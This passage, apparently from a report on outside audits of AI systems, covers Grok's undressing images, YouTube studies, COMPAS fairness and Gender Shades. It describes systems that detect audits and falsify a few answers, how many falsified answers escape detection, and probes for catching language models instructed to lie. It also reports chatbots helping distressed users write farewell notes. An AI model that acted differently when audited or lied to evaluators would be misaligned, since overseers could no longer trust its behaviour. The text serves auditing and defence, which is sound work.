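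Simulated users are more useful if they resemble real ones, and developers know the most about their real users. Transluce, the nonprofit that tested OpenAI's o3, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Recruiting people in that state to test a chatbot would be unethical. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that AI companies scanned a week of their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to build the simulations. Newer models were less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were too willing to help with a farewell note even when the user's distress was apparent. The patterns probably made the test more realistic, but they also made it depend on what the companies chose to look for and share.

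### Collecting what a system has already produced

When auditors scrape a system, they collect output that real people have already requested, so they don't have to invent users. This only works if the output is public. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was unusually open to scraping because it answered requests publicly from an account on X (formerly Twitter). In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress the people in other users' photographs.

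Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics collected 20,000 of the images on 2 January 2026, without filtering by content. They dated from 25 December to 1 January, and about 8,500 users had requested them. Google's Gemini model then recorded whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. In *Grok Unleashed* (2026), Bouchaud reports that 53% of the images showed someone in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. A check of that size would reveal large classification errors, but not an error of a few percentage points.

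Bouchaud also found that 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, though most of these were not sexualised. Bouchaud reviewed that 2% by hand and identified 30 images, about 0.15% of the whole collection, that showed girls or young women in minimal attire.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December. It classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of children, according to The Decoder. Because the sample was random, CCDH could multiply these shares by the total, which gave about three million sexualised images, some 23,000 of them of children. Bouchaud, by contrast, declined to generalise from a sample that was neither exhaustive nor designed to represent the whole period. CCDH's estimate for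 images of children is much less certain than its overall estimate because it rests on only 101 images.

The New York Times made a third estimate, reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or at least 1.8 million, were sexual images of women.

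| Count | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 20,000 at random, from 11 days starting 29 December | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |

These figures are compatible. The Times counted only women and chose a conservative estimate, while CCDH counted everyone and included any photorealistic picture of a person in swimwear, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Bouchaud's collection ended on 1 January, the day after Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, so it missed most of the surge in requests that followed. In a fourth count, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh covered every hour of a single day and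 found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). CCDH's estimate works out at about 11,400 an hour, and the gap may come partly from definitions and partly from the choice of day. All four counts show that the images were very common.

An image alone doesn't show whether the person in it consented, or whether they were already wearing a bikini in the original photo. The requests provide some of this missing information. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, and found that 95% were replies to other posts. In 97.5% of these replies, the person who mentioned Grok was not the author of the original post. This makes it implausible that most people were editing pictures of themselves, but the figures cover every kind of request, including ordinary questions,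 so they don't give a rate of non-consensual images.

Repeating the collection can show whether a company has fixed a problem. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January, after X had restricted the feature. But these counts cover only what Grok posted publicly on X, and an auditor who relied on them alone would have thought the problem was nearly over. When AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations from Grok's separate app and website, most of the content showed nudity or sexual acts.

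Researchers who scrape data also risk being sued. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier collection of data from X. Asking for the data is safer but doesn't always work. For a study of "nudify" apps, AlgorithmWatch asked X for data under an EU law that entitles some researchers to it, and X refused. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that Apple and Google made the same kind of access relatively straightforward for their app stores.

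### Data from volunteers

Scraping misses what a platform shows one person in private, such as a feed of recommended videos, but volunteers can donate that data. The auditor usually writes a browser extension, a small program that volunteers add to their web browser, which records what the platform shows them during normal use. This avoids relying on people's memories, which Sandvig and colleagues worried would be faulty, but the auditor has to recruit thousands of people and protect their private data.

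The Mozilla Foundation did this twice with YouTube. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers installed an extension called RegretsReporter. They could report videos they wished they hadn't watched, and the extension sent Mozilla each reported video and how they had reached it. Between July 2020 and May 2021, they sent 3,362 reports from 91 countries. Research assistants at the University of Exeter reviewed reported videos and judged that about 12% either broke YouTube's rules or should not have been recommended under them.

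Mozilla's most quoted result, that 71% of the reported videos had come from YouTube's recommendations, is weaker evidence than it sounds. A YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for about 70% of the time people spent watching, so one would expect roughly 71% if recommended videos were no worse than others. Mozilla's better result, which took account of how much people watched, was that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a video that YouTube had recommended than one they had searched for.

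Even that doesn't prove the recommendation software was at fault. People who search for a video know what they are looking for, so they may be less likely to regret it whatever the software does. The volunteers had also chosen to join a project about regrettable videos, and at least nine in ten of them never reported one. YouTube replied that recommendations now accounted for well under 1% of viewing of "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules, but Mozilla could not check that number.

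The second study, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), avoided most of these problems by using random assignment. YouTube offers several ways to reject a video, and many users complained that none of them worked. Mozilla's extension added a single "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to groups, and the button sent YouTube a different signal for each group. In the control group, it sent nothing. The 22,722 participants donated data on more than 567 million recommendations.

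Mozilla then measured how often YouTube kept recommending videos similar to the rejected ones. Research assistants judged whether pairs of videos were similar, and Mozilla trained a model on their judgements to rate the rest. Compared with sending no signal, the four signals prevented the following shares of unwanted recommendations.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
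|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The "Not interested" button had the least effect, although its label most plainly describes what a user wants. YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. This matters because someone who rejects one football video may still like football, and Mozilla's method would count the next football video as a failure. But Mozilla applied the same rule to every group, so the rule can't easily explain why one button worked about four times as well as another.

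Volunteers' data also has gaps, since a desktop browser extension misses what people watch on their phones. The people who install one are probably more worried about technology than most. Randomly assigning volunteers to groups allows a fair comparison between the groups, but it doesn't make the volunteers typical of all users.

### Records requests and leaks

Some systems have no public interface. A welfare recipient can't log in to a fraud-detection model and try different answers, and may not know that it exists. But if a public body runs the model, a journalist can often request documents about it under freedom of information law. The request has to name the right items, such as the list of variables, the code, the trained model and any internal evaluation. Agencies often refuse to release at least some of these, arguing that disclosure would help people cheat, and the journalist then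 has to appeal or negotiate.

Lighthouse Reports used records requests to get Rotterdam's fraud-detection model and its training data, and published its analysis with WIRED in March 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*. The city had run the model on its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, family situation, fluency in Dutch and comments by caseworkers. It was trained on the records of 12,707 people the city had already investigated.

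With a working copy, the reporters could run the algorithm on data, which Sandvig and colleagues thought a code audit would need. They fed in profiles, changed one characteristic at a time and saw how the risk score changed. Being a woman, being young, having children and struggling with Dutch could all raise the score. No outside tester could have done this with real applicants, because applying for benefits under a false identity is a crime and the city never told people their scores.

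The method has its own limits. Changing one characteristic can produce an unlikely person, such as a recent immigrant with a lifetime of Dutch employment records, and a reporter learns little from the model's score for such a person. Higher scores for women also don't establish whether women broke the rules more often. Neither do the training records, which covered only people the city had picked for investigation, not all of whom it had picked at random. Rotterdam had also stopped using the model more than a year before Lighthouse published. Records requests often have this drawback because they can take longer than a software version stays in use.

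Freedom of information laws rarely apply to private companies, so evidence from inside a company tends to come from leaks. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents, including the company's own research on how Instagram affected teenagers. The documents showed what Facebook's staff knew, which no outside audit could have done. But the leaker chooses what to copy, researchers can't repeat the collection, and the company can call the selection misleading, as Facebook did.

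### Looking through training data

A few developers publish their training data, which lets auditors look for harmful material before anyone sees it in a model's output. The most studied example comes from LAION, a German nonprofit that assembled very large collections of image links and captions from the web. Auditors have to download the images separately. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on part of one such collection, LAION-5B, which has more than five billion entries.

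Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined an earlier collection of 400 million entries in *Multimodal datasets: misogyny, pornography, and malignant stereotypes* (2021). They searched it with ordinary words and found that innocuous terms connected with women or ethnic groups brought up pornography. The collection also contained racist slurs and images of rape. A search like this shows that such material is present, but not how common it is.

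In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues used hate-speech detection software to compare samples of captions from LAION's first collection and a later one of about two billion entries. The rate of hateful captions was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection, which counts against some developers' hope that sheer quantity would dilute bad material. Such detectors make mistakes, particularly with slang and reclaimed slurs, but because the same detector examined both collections, the comparison is more reliable than either rate alone.

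The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied abuse of online platforms, had a harder problem because it was looking for child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to possess even for research. David Thiel, who led the work, found a way to search without viewing or keeping the images. LAION had already labeled each entry with a computer's estimate of how likely the image was to be unsafe. Thiel sent the links from the highest-scoring entries to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the matches.

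Thiel's report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), found 3,226 suspected cases in the LAION-5B dataset, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The true number was almost certainly higher, because fingerprints identify only images already catalogued and many of the links had stopped working. Stability AI replied that it had trained its models on a filtered part of the dataset. The reply points to the method's main weakness, which is that finding something in a dataset doesn't show that a particular model learned from it, let alone that the model reproduces it. An auditor has to test the model to find that out.

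LAION withdrew its datasets in December 2023 and released a cleaned version the following August. Taking down illegal material was clearly right, but it also made the original datasets harder to study, and other developers may have concluded that publishing training data leads to trouble. Most leading companies don't publish theirs, so this kind of audit is mainly possible for the most open developers.

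### Cost, realism and the risk of being blocked

An auditor's choice of method depends on the question, the money and legal support available, and how the developer is likely to react. These are rough judgements and may not fit every project.

| Method | Cost | Realism | Legal exposure | Can the developer detect or block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions through an API or app | Low through an API, higher by hand | High in the app, less certain through an API | Usually low, though terms of use may restrict testing | Easily, because each query comes from an account |
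| Automated accounts | Moderate | Depends on how lifelike the accounts are | High, because terms usually ban fake accounts | Often, from their unnatural behaviour |
| Scraping | Low to collect, more to classify | High for public output, none for private use | High | Often, by limiting downloads or requiring a login |
| Volunteers' data | High | High, if the volunteers are varied enough | Moderate, with duties to protect their privacy | With difficulty, though a redesigned page can break the extension |
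| Records and leaks | Months of staff time | High, but perhaps for an old version | Low for a request, high for a leaker | A public body can refuse, but leaks are hard to stop |
| Public training data | Moderate to high, mostly for computing | Low, because nobody observes the system in use | Usually low, but serious if the data is illegal | It can't detect the study, but it can withdraw the data |

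The cheapest methods are also among the easiest to stop. A team that relies on an API key or a scraper can lose its project in an afternoon if the company blocks its access, whereas YouTube would have had to interfere with the browsers of more than 20,000 users to stop Mozilla's second study. But recruiting volunteers is expensive and takes too long for a small group with an urgent question. AI Forensics published its first Grok figures within days of collecting the images, while the feature was still open to everyone on X.

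Instead of blocking an auditor it recognises, a developer could show them better behaviour than other users get. Volkswagen did this to emissions testers for years, using software that detected a test and cut its diesel cars' pollution until the test ended. An AI company could do the same with accounts it associates with researchers, and a test that used only those accounts would not reveal it. Auditors can guard against this by collecting some of the same evidence from volunteers' ordinary accounts, which are much harder for a company to single out.

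## What outside testing can and cannot establish

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 200 voting questions in English and 200 in Spanish, and finds that 20% of the English answers and 30% of the Spanish answers are wrong. Another 200 questions in each language would have produced a slightly different gap, so the auditor needs to know how much of the 10-point gap could be due to chance.

### How many questions are enough

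The standard error estimates how much a result would vary from one sample of questions to the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate it for tests of language models. If r₁ and r₂ are the two error rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions behind them, the standard error of the difference is

√[ r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ ]

In the example, the standard error of the gap is √(0.3 × 0.7/200 + 0.2 × 0.8/200), or about 4.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, from about 1.6 to 18.4 points. If many auditors repeated the test with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true gap. The chatbot is probably worse in Spanish, but the auditor can't tell whether the difference is small or large. Halving the width of the interval takes four times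 as many questions, so with 800 in each language it narrows to about 5.8 to 14.2 points.

The same arithmetic applies to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimates of how many sexualised images Grok posted. Its estimate of about 23,000 images of children has a 95% interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and its overall estimate of three million has a margin of error of about 1%. Neither margin accounts for images the researchers misclassified, and those mistakes could easily matter more than sampling error.

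The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. An auditor might write 40 questions and word each one five ways to get 200 queries per language. If the chatbot gets a question right or wrong regardless of wording, those 200 queries provide no more information than 40 would. The interval then runs from about −9 to 29 points, which includes zero, meaning no gap.

Real cases usually fall somewhere in between, and auditors can handle them with a clustered standard error, which accounts for how closely results agree within each group of related questions. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both the clustered and the ordinary standard error for the company's models on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered error was three times as large, so the test was only about as precise as 1,000 unrelated questions would have been.

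Asking the same question repeatedly makes a chatbot's score a little more precise, because its answers vary by chance. In Miller's idealised example, asking every question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, warns that chance can make one model's scores on two runs of the same test differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

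An auditor can also narrow the interval without extra queries by using the same questions for both groups, much as researchers send employers matching résumés. If the questions that are hard in English are also hard in Spanish, the auditor can compare the results question by question and remove the variation that the two languages share. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the interval in the example shrinks from 1.6–18.4 points to about 4.0–16.0.

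None of this helps if the questions are unlike the ones people ask. Adding more such questions would only make the auditor more certain about a situation users seldom face.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

A confidence interval applies to the system as it was during the test, and the developer may have changed it since. In 2025, altered standing instructions for Grok reached users on X three times. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

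To find out how often such changes happen, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models to other software. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the team looked for shifts in the averages. They found 37 suspected changes that the companies had not disclosed. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and some of the changes may have been too small to affect an audit. It also works only where a company reveals the probabilities. Of the endpoints the team could reach through one large gateway, 23% revealed them.

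Developers often publish safety results without giving outsiders a way to match them to the product. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. Seven published safety figures, but none let an outsider verify that the model answering a query was the one behind those figures. The name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over 19 months. Seven of the nine companies also ran a consumer chatbot, and none of these disclosed which dated version it was using. The obstacle isn't mainly technical, since the hosting company Replicate already labels each version with a code derived from its contents.

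This makes it hard to replicate an audit. If a second team repeats the voting test a month later and finds 12% of the English answers wrong instead of 20%, the company may have fixed the problem or changed the model for some other reason, or the first team may have made a mistake. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that evaluators keep access to a model after newer versions replace it. An auditor without that access can at least save every reply with its date, and repeat a fixed set of questions throughout the study to see whether the answers change.

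### COMPAS and the choice of measure

Auditors can have plenty of data on a stable system and still disagree about whether it is fair. The best-known case is ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a tool for courts from the company Northpointe that scores the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters got two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, through a records request and matched them to later criminal records. The reporters treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

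| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share flagged as risky (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those who reoffended, share not flagged (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those flagged, share who reoffended (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged. Northpointe replied that the right test was whether flagged defendants in both groups were equally likely to reoffend, and that the score passed because about 60% of those flagged in each group did. Accounting for sampling error doesn't settle the dispute, because both claims remain consistent with the data. The gap in false positive rates is 21 percentage points, give or take 3, which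 is too large to be due to chance. The gap in predictive value is 3.8 points, give or take 3.9, which is consistent with no difference.

Both sides had their numbers right. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why the two results go together. For any group and any cutoff score,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

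Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. FPR is the false positive rate, PPV is the positive predictive value and FNR is the false negative rate, as in the table.

To illustrate the formula, take two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the score flags 60% of them, or 300. Since only 60% of flags are correct, there must be 500 flags in total. The other 200 flags fall on the 500 people who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%. In the second group the base rate is 30%. The score correctly flags 180 of the 300 people who reoffend and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, so the false positive rate is about 17%.

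When two groups have different base rates, an imperfect score with equal predictive value for both can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Putting the white defendants' base rate into the formula for Black defendants' false positive rate lowers it from 45% to 27%, so the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap that ProPublica found.

That doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. The base rates count arrests, and if police are quicker to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same offence, policing accounts for part of the difference between the base rates. The false positive rate also matters to defendants. If a flag added a year to a sentence, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants. ProPublica made a similar point in its answer to Northpointe,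 writing that the score looks very different to a defendant than to a judge. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are meant to direct help to people instead of punishment, and a false positive on one of those scores may do no harm.

The choice of cutoff also affects the results. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as a prediction of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

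Because ProPublica published its data, other researchers could also find its mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that the reporters had applied the two-year limit only to people who did not reoffend, and so had kept over 40% too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, so the base rates and predictive values in the table are too high. The correction has little effect on the disputed false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

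ProPublica and Northpointe could not have settled which measure to prefer by collecting more data. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Auditors still have to pick a measure, and their findings are easier to trust if they explain their choice and publish the four counts (correct and incorrect flags, correct and incorrect non-flags) so that anyone can calculate the other measures.

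### When a company manipulates an audit

All of this assumes that the auditor sees what ordinary users see, which was not true in Volkswagen's emissions tests. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes a milder case. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public Ad Library to judge how well the company dealt with scam advertisements. According to internal documents, Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find such ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. The aim stated in the documents was to make the ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

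Meta replied that the deletions were not misleading, because deleting an ad from the library also removes it from its platforms. The deletions did remove some real scams, but they also made the regulators' searches a poor guide to how many scams were left.

A company that can tell when its AI system is being audited may need to falsify very few answers to pass. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider an audit that compares how often a system approves people in two groups, for example for loans. With 200 applicants in each group, one false answer moves a group's approval rate by half a point, so a company can hide a one-point gap by falsifying two of the 400 answers. In general, it has to falsify at least (d − ε) × n answers, where d is the true gap, ε is the largest gap the auditor will accept and n is the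 size of the smaller group. If the true gap were 10 points and the auditor accepted 5, the company would need ten false answers in this audit, but it might need only one if one group had 20 people.

Auditors can check for false answers by including some questions whose honest answers they already know, perhaps because they asked them earlier from an ordinary account. If the company can't tell which questions these are, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ, where m is the number of false answers, n is now the total number of questions and k is the number of check questions. With 50 check questions among 400, an auditor would have a 92% chance of catching a company that falsified 20 answers to hide a 10-point gap, but only a 22% chance of catching one that falsified two. Such small deceptions matter most when a company is just over a legal limit.

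Godinot and colleagues propose a stronger defence, in which the company has to answer many more questions than the audit will use. A cryptographic technique then lets the auditor read a selection of the answers without the company learning which ones. To cheat, the company therefore has to falsify many more answers, which makes it more likely to get caught. But this requires the company's cooperation, which a regulator can demand and an uninvited outsider can't. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) says that earlier cryptographic schemes had not yet been adopted because they are intrusive and technically restrictive.

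Most of this research also assumes the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead considers a platform that acts through a colluding auditor. Keeping the questions secret from the platform doesn't help if the auditor passes them on.

### How much access matters

Access to a model's internals would make some kinds of cheating harder, and Casper and colleagues give several other reasons for it, including that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. If 3,000 randomly chosen questions produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1% (as a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of questions). At that rate, a system that answers a million such questions a day would fail about a thousand times a day. Random questions are even less likely to find failures that only unusual inputs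 trigger.

An auditor with the model's weights can search more effectively for inputs that make the model fail, by calculating which changes to an input would bring it closer to failure. They can also train the model a little further to see whether it still has dangerous knowledge that it normally refuses to share. They can test the model separately from its filters, which shows the developer which part needs fixing.

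Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might pander to its user's politics to show the value of examining a model's internals. An auditor can look for pandering in many conversations, but finding none proves little. The auditor would have much better evidence that the chatbot couldn't pander in this way if its internal activity contained no trace of whether the user was liberal or conservative.

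Charnock and colleagues add that an auditor who can use only the public product may hit query limits before collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result, and that the product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do. However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that auditors can use black-box tests on very different systems, because the tests don't depend on how a model works inside.

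These arguments leave open how much a given audit would gain from more access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They simulated the auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, and trained it to carry out an audit. They varied the probe's access to the internals of the model being audited, the number of queries it could make, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

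In the first of Goyal and colleagues' three tasks, the probe estimated a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. They trained 1,650 small models with gaps of various sizes for this task. The number of queries and the amount of computing power mattered most. For reasonably large probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the model's internals usually reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because a fairness gap is defined by the model's outputs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

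The second task was to catch a developer that answers a query dishonestly by reporting the model's response to a different input. This task and the third were scored by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false answer than to a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

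Across 1,500 more small models, a probe that saw only the predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. Adding the model's raw score and internal layers raised the average to about 0.7, so even full access left many false answers undetected on average. The result for predictions alone is less discouraging than it seems, because the probe had nothing to compare them with, whereas an auditor can use check questions or volunteers' ordinary accounts for comparison.

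For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four real open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The probe had to detect lies in replies from models that researchers had instructed either to lie or to tell the truth. Its AUROC was about 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations and no access to the hidden layers. Access to one hidden layer raised this to 0.98, and further layers added little, except on Mistral. With that one layer and only 100 examples, the AUROC was still 0.92.

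These probes had learned patterns partly specific to the kind of lie they were trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds, such as a model denying knowledge it has, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and all the data. On one kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Adding training examples often made the results slightly worse, probably because the probes became more closely fitted to the lies in the training data. An auditor of a commercial chatbot doesn't know in advance how it might lie, so 0.67 is probably the more realistic figure.

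As with COMPAS, the base rate matters when judging a lie detector. An AUROC of 0.98 doesn't mean that 98% of the replies it flags are lies. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If 10 replies in every 1,000 are lies, it will flag nine lies and about 50 honest replies, so only about 15% of the replies it flags will be lies.

The experiments were also far from real audits. The models in the first two tasks had only five inputs and learned from artificial data. Goyal and colleagues knew the true answer for every model and could train their probes on it, but an outside auditor doesn't yet know the answer. Many of their charts show the best of 64 runs, which makes the results look better, although they note that a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. They didn't test what an auditor gains from retraining a model or reading its training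 data and documentation, so they haven't refuted Casper and colleagues on the value of any of these.

The fairness result is the most likely to carry over, because it follows from the definition of a fairness gap. A company that keeps its model's internals secret could still allow a proper test of discrimination by letting auditors query the model enough times, provided it handles their queries as it would anyone else's.

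## What happens after an audit is published

An auditor who finds a fault publishes it, sometimes after warning the developer, and tries to interest journalists. The developer usually replies and sometimes fixes the system. Regulators, courts or customers may force the developer to do more. Hardly anyone involved has a duty to act, and many audits get no further than publication.

### Gender Shades

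*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is an audit that is unusually well documented at almost every step. It tested three commercial products that guess whether a face is male or female: one from Microsoft, one from IBM, and Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii. Light-skinned people made up about 80% of one widely used US government collection of test photographs, so a product could fail on dark-skinned people and still score well on it.

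Buolamwini and Gebru assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin tones and the many women in their parliaments. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest grades as "lighter" and the rest as "darker".

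In spring 2017, IBM's product misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men. The paper's abstract instead compares the 34.7% with 0.8%, which was Face++'s error rate on lighter-skinned men and the highest of the three products' rates for that group. IBM's own gap was slightly wider than the one in the abstract. The photographs included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the 34.7% has a margin of error of about six points, far too small to explain the gap.

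Photo quality did not fully explain the errors. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa's parliament, whose portraits were consistent and whose members had a wide range of skin tones. Every error that Microsoft's product made there was on a darker-skinned woman. Skin tone may not fully explain the errors either. The researchers suggested that the products' training data may also have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman.

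### Notice to the companies

On 19 December 2017, before publication, the researchers sent all three companies the paper with the company names removed. The New York Times named the companies about seven weeks later, on 9 February 2018. Computer security researchers use a similar procedure, giving a product's maker a limited time to fix a flaw before they announce it.

Advance notice lets a company correct an auditor's mistakes and start fixing the problems. It also gives the company time to prepare its publicity, or to change the product so that it can call the finding out of date. A fixed publication date at least stops the company from delaying forever. Even seven weeks would be too long when people are being harmed every hour, as they were while Grok was generating images of strangers undressed on request.

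IBM had a new model by the time the study came out. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, called it "much more balanced" in comments published by the MIT Media Lab. Buolamwini presented IBM's new results alongside her own. IBM released its update 66 days after the notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

### Did naming the companies work?

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the photographs through the products again in August 2018 and published the results in January 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. They also tested products from Amazon and from Kairos, a small face recognition firm, two companies that Gender Shades had not tested or named.

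| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error on all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Raji and Buolamwini concluded that naming the three companies publicly had pushed them to improve. They argued that naming competitors together adds to the pressure, because none wants to be the last to fix its product. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them.

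The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody had tested the two companies' products on these photographs in 2017, so the products could have improved just as much from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also chose the companies deliberately, Amazon because it sold face recognition to police and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with Gender Shades. Kairos still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women, even though its founder had taken the study seriously.

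Darker-skinned women gained most, but that is weak evidence of the audit's influence. The error rate for lighter-skinned men was already below 1%, so almost any general improvement would have helped darker-skinned women more.

The named companies were also warned privately and covered in the press. Seven of IBM's nine and a half weeks had passed before the newspaper named it, and it may have done most of the work by then. To isolate the effect of naming, researchers would have to warn many companies privately and then name a random half of them. The audit very probably hastened the repairs, but how much naming contributed is unknown.

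How well the repairs worked is also debatable. The companies never received the photographs, but the published paper explained how to assemble a similar set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini had found 17%. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticised the research over this discrepancy, though it wrongly attributed the 17% to the first study. IBM had counted only answers in which its software had at least 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini had counted every answer. In the 2017 test, the IBM software's confidence was close to 100% for lighter-skinned people but fell as low as about 75% for darker-skinned women, so a 99% cut-off could easily have removed many of the faces that were hardest to classify.

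Face recognition was still unfair in other ways after systems got better at guessing gender. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tested 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Black and Asian faces as for white ones.

### Amazon's objections

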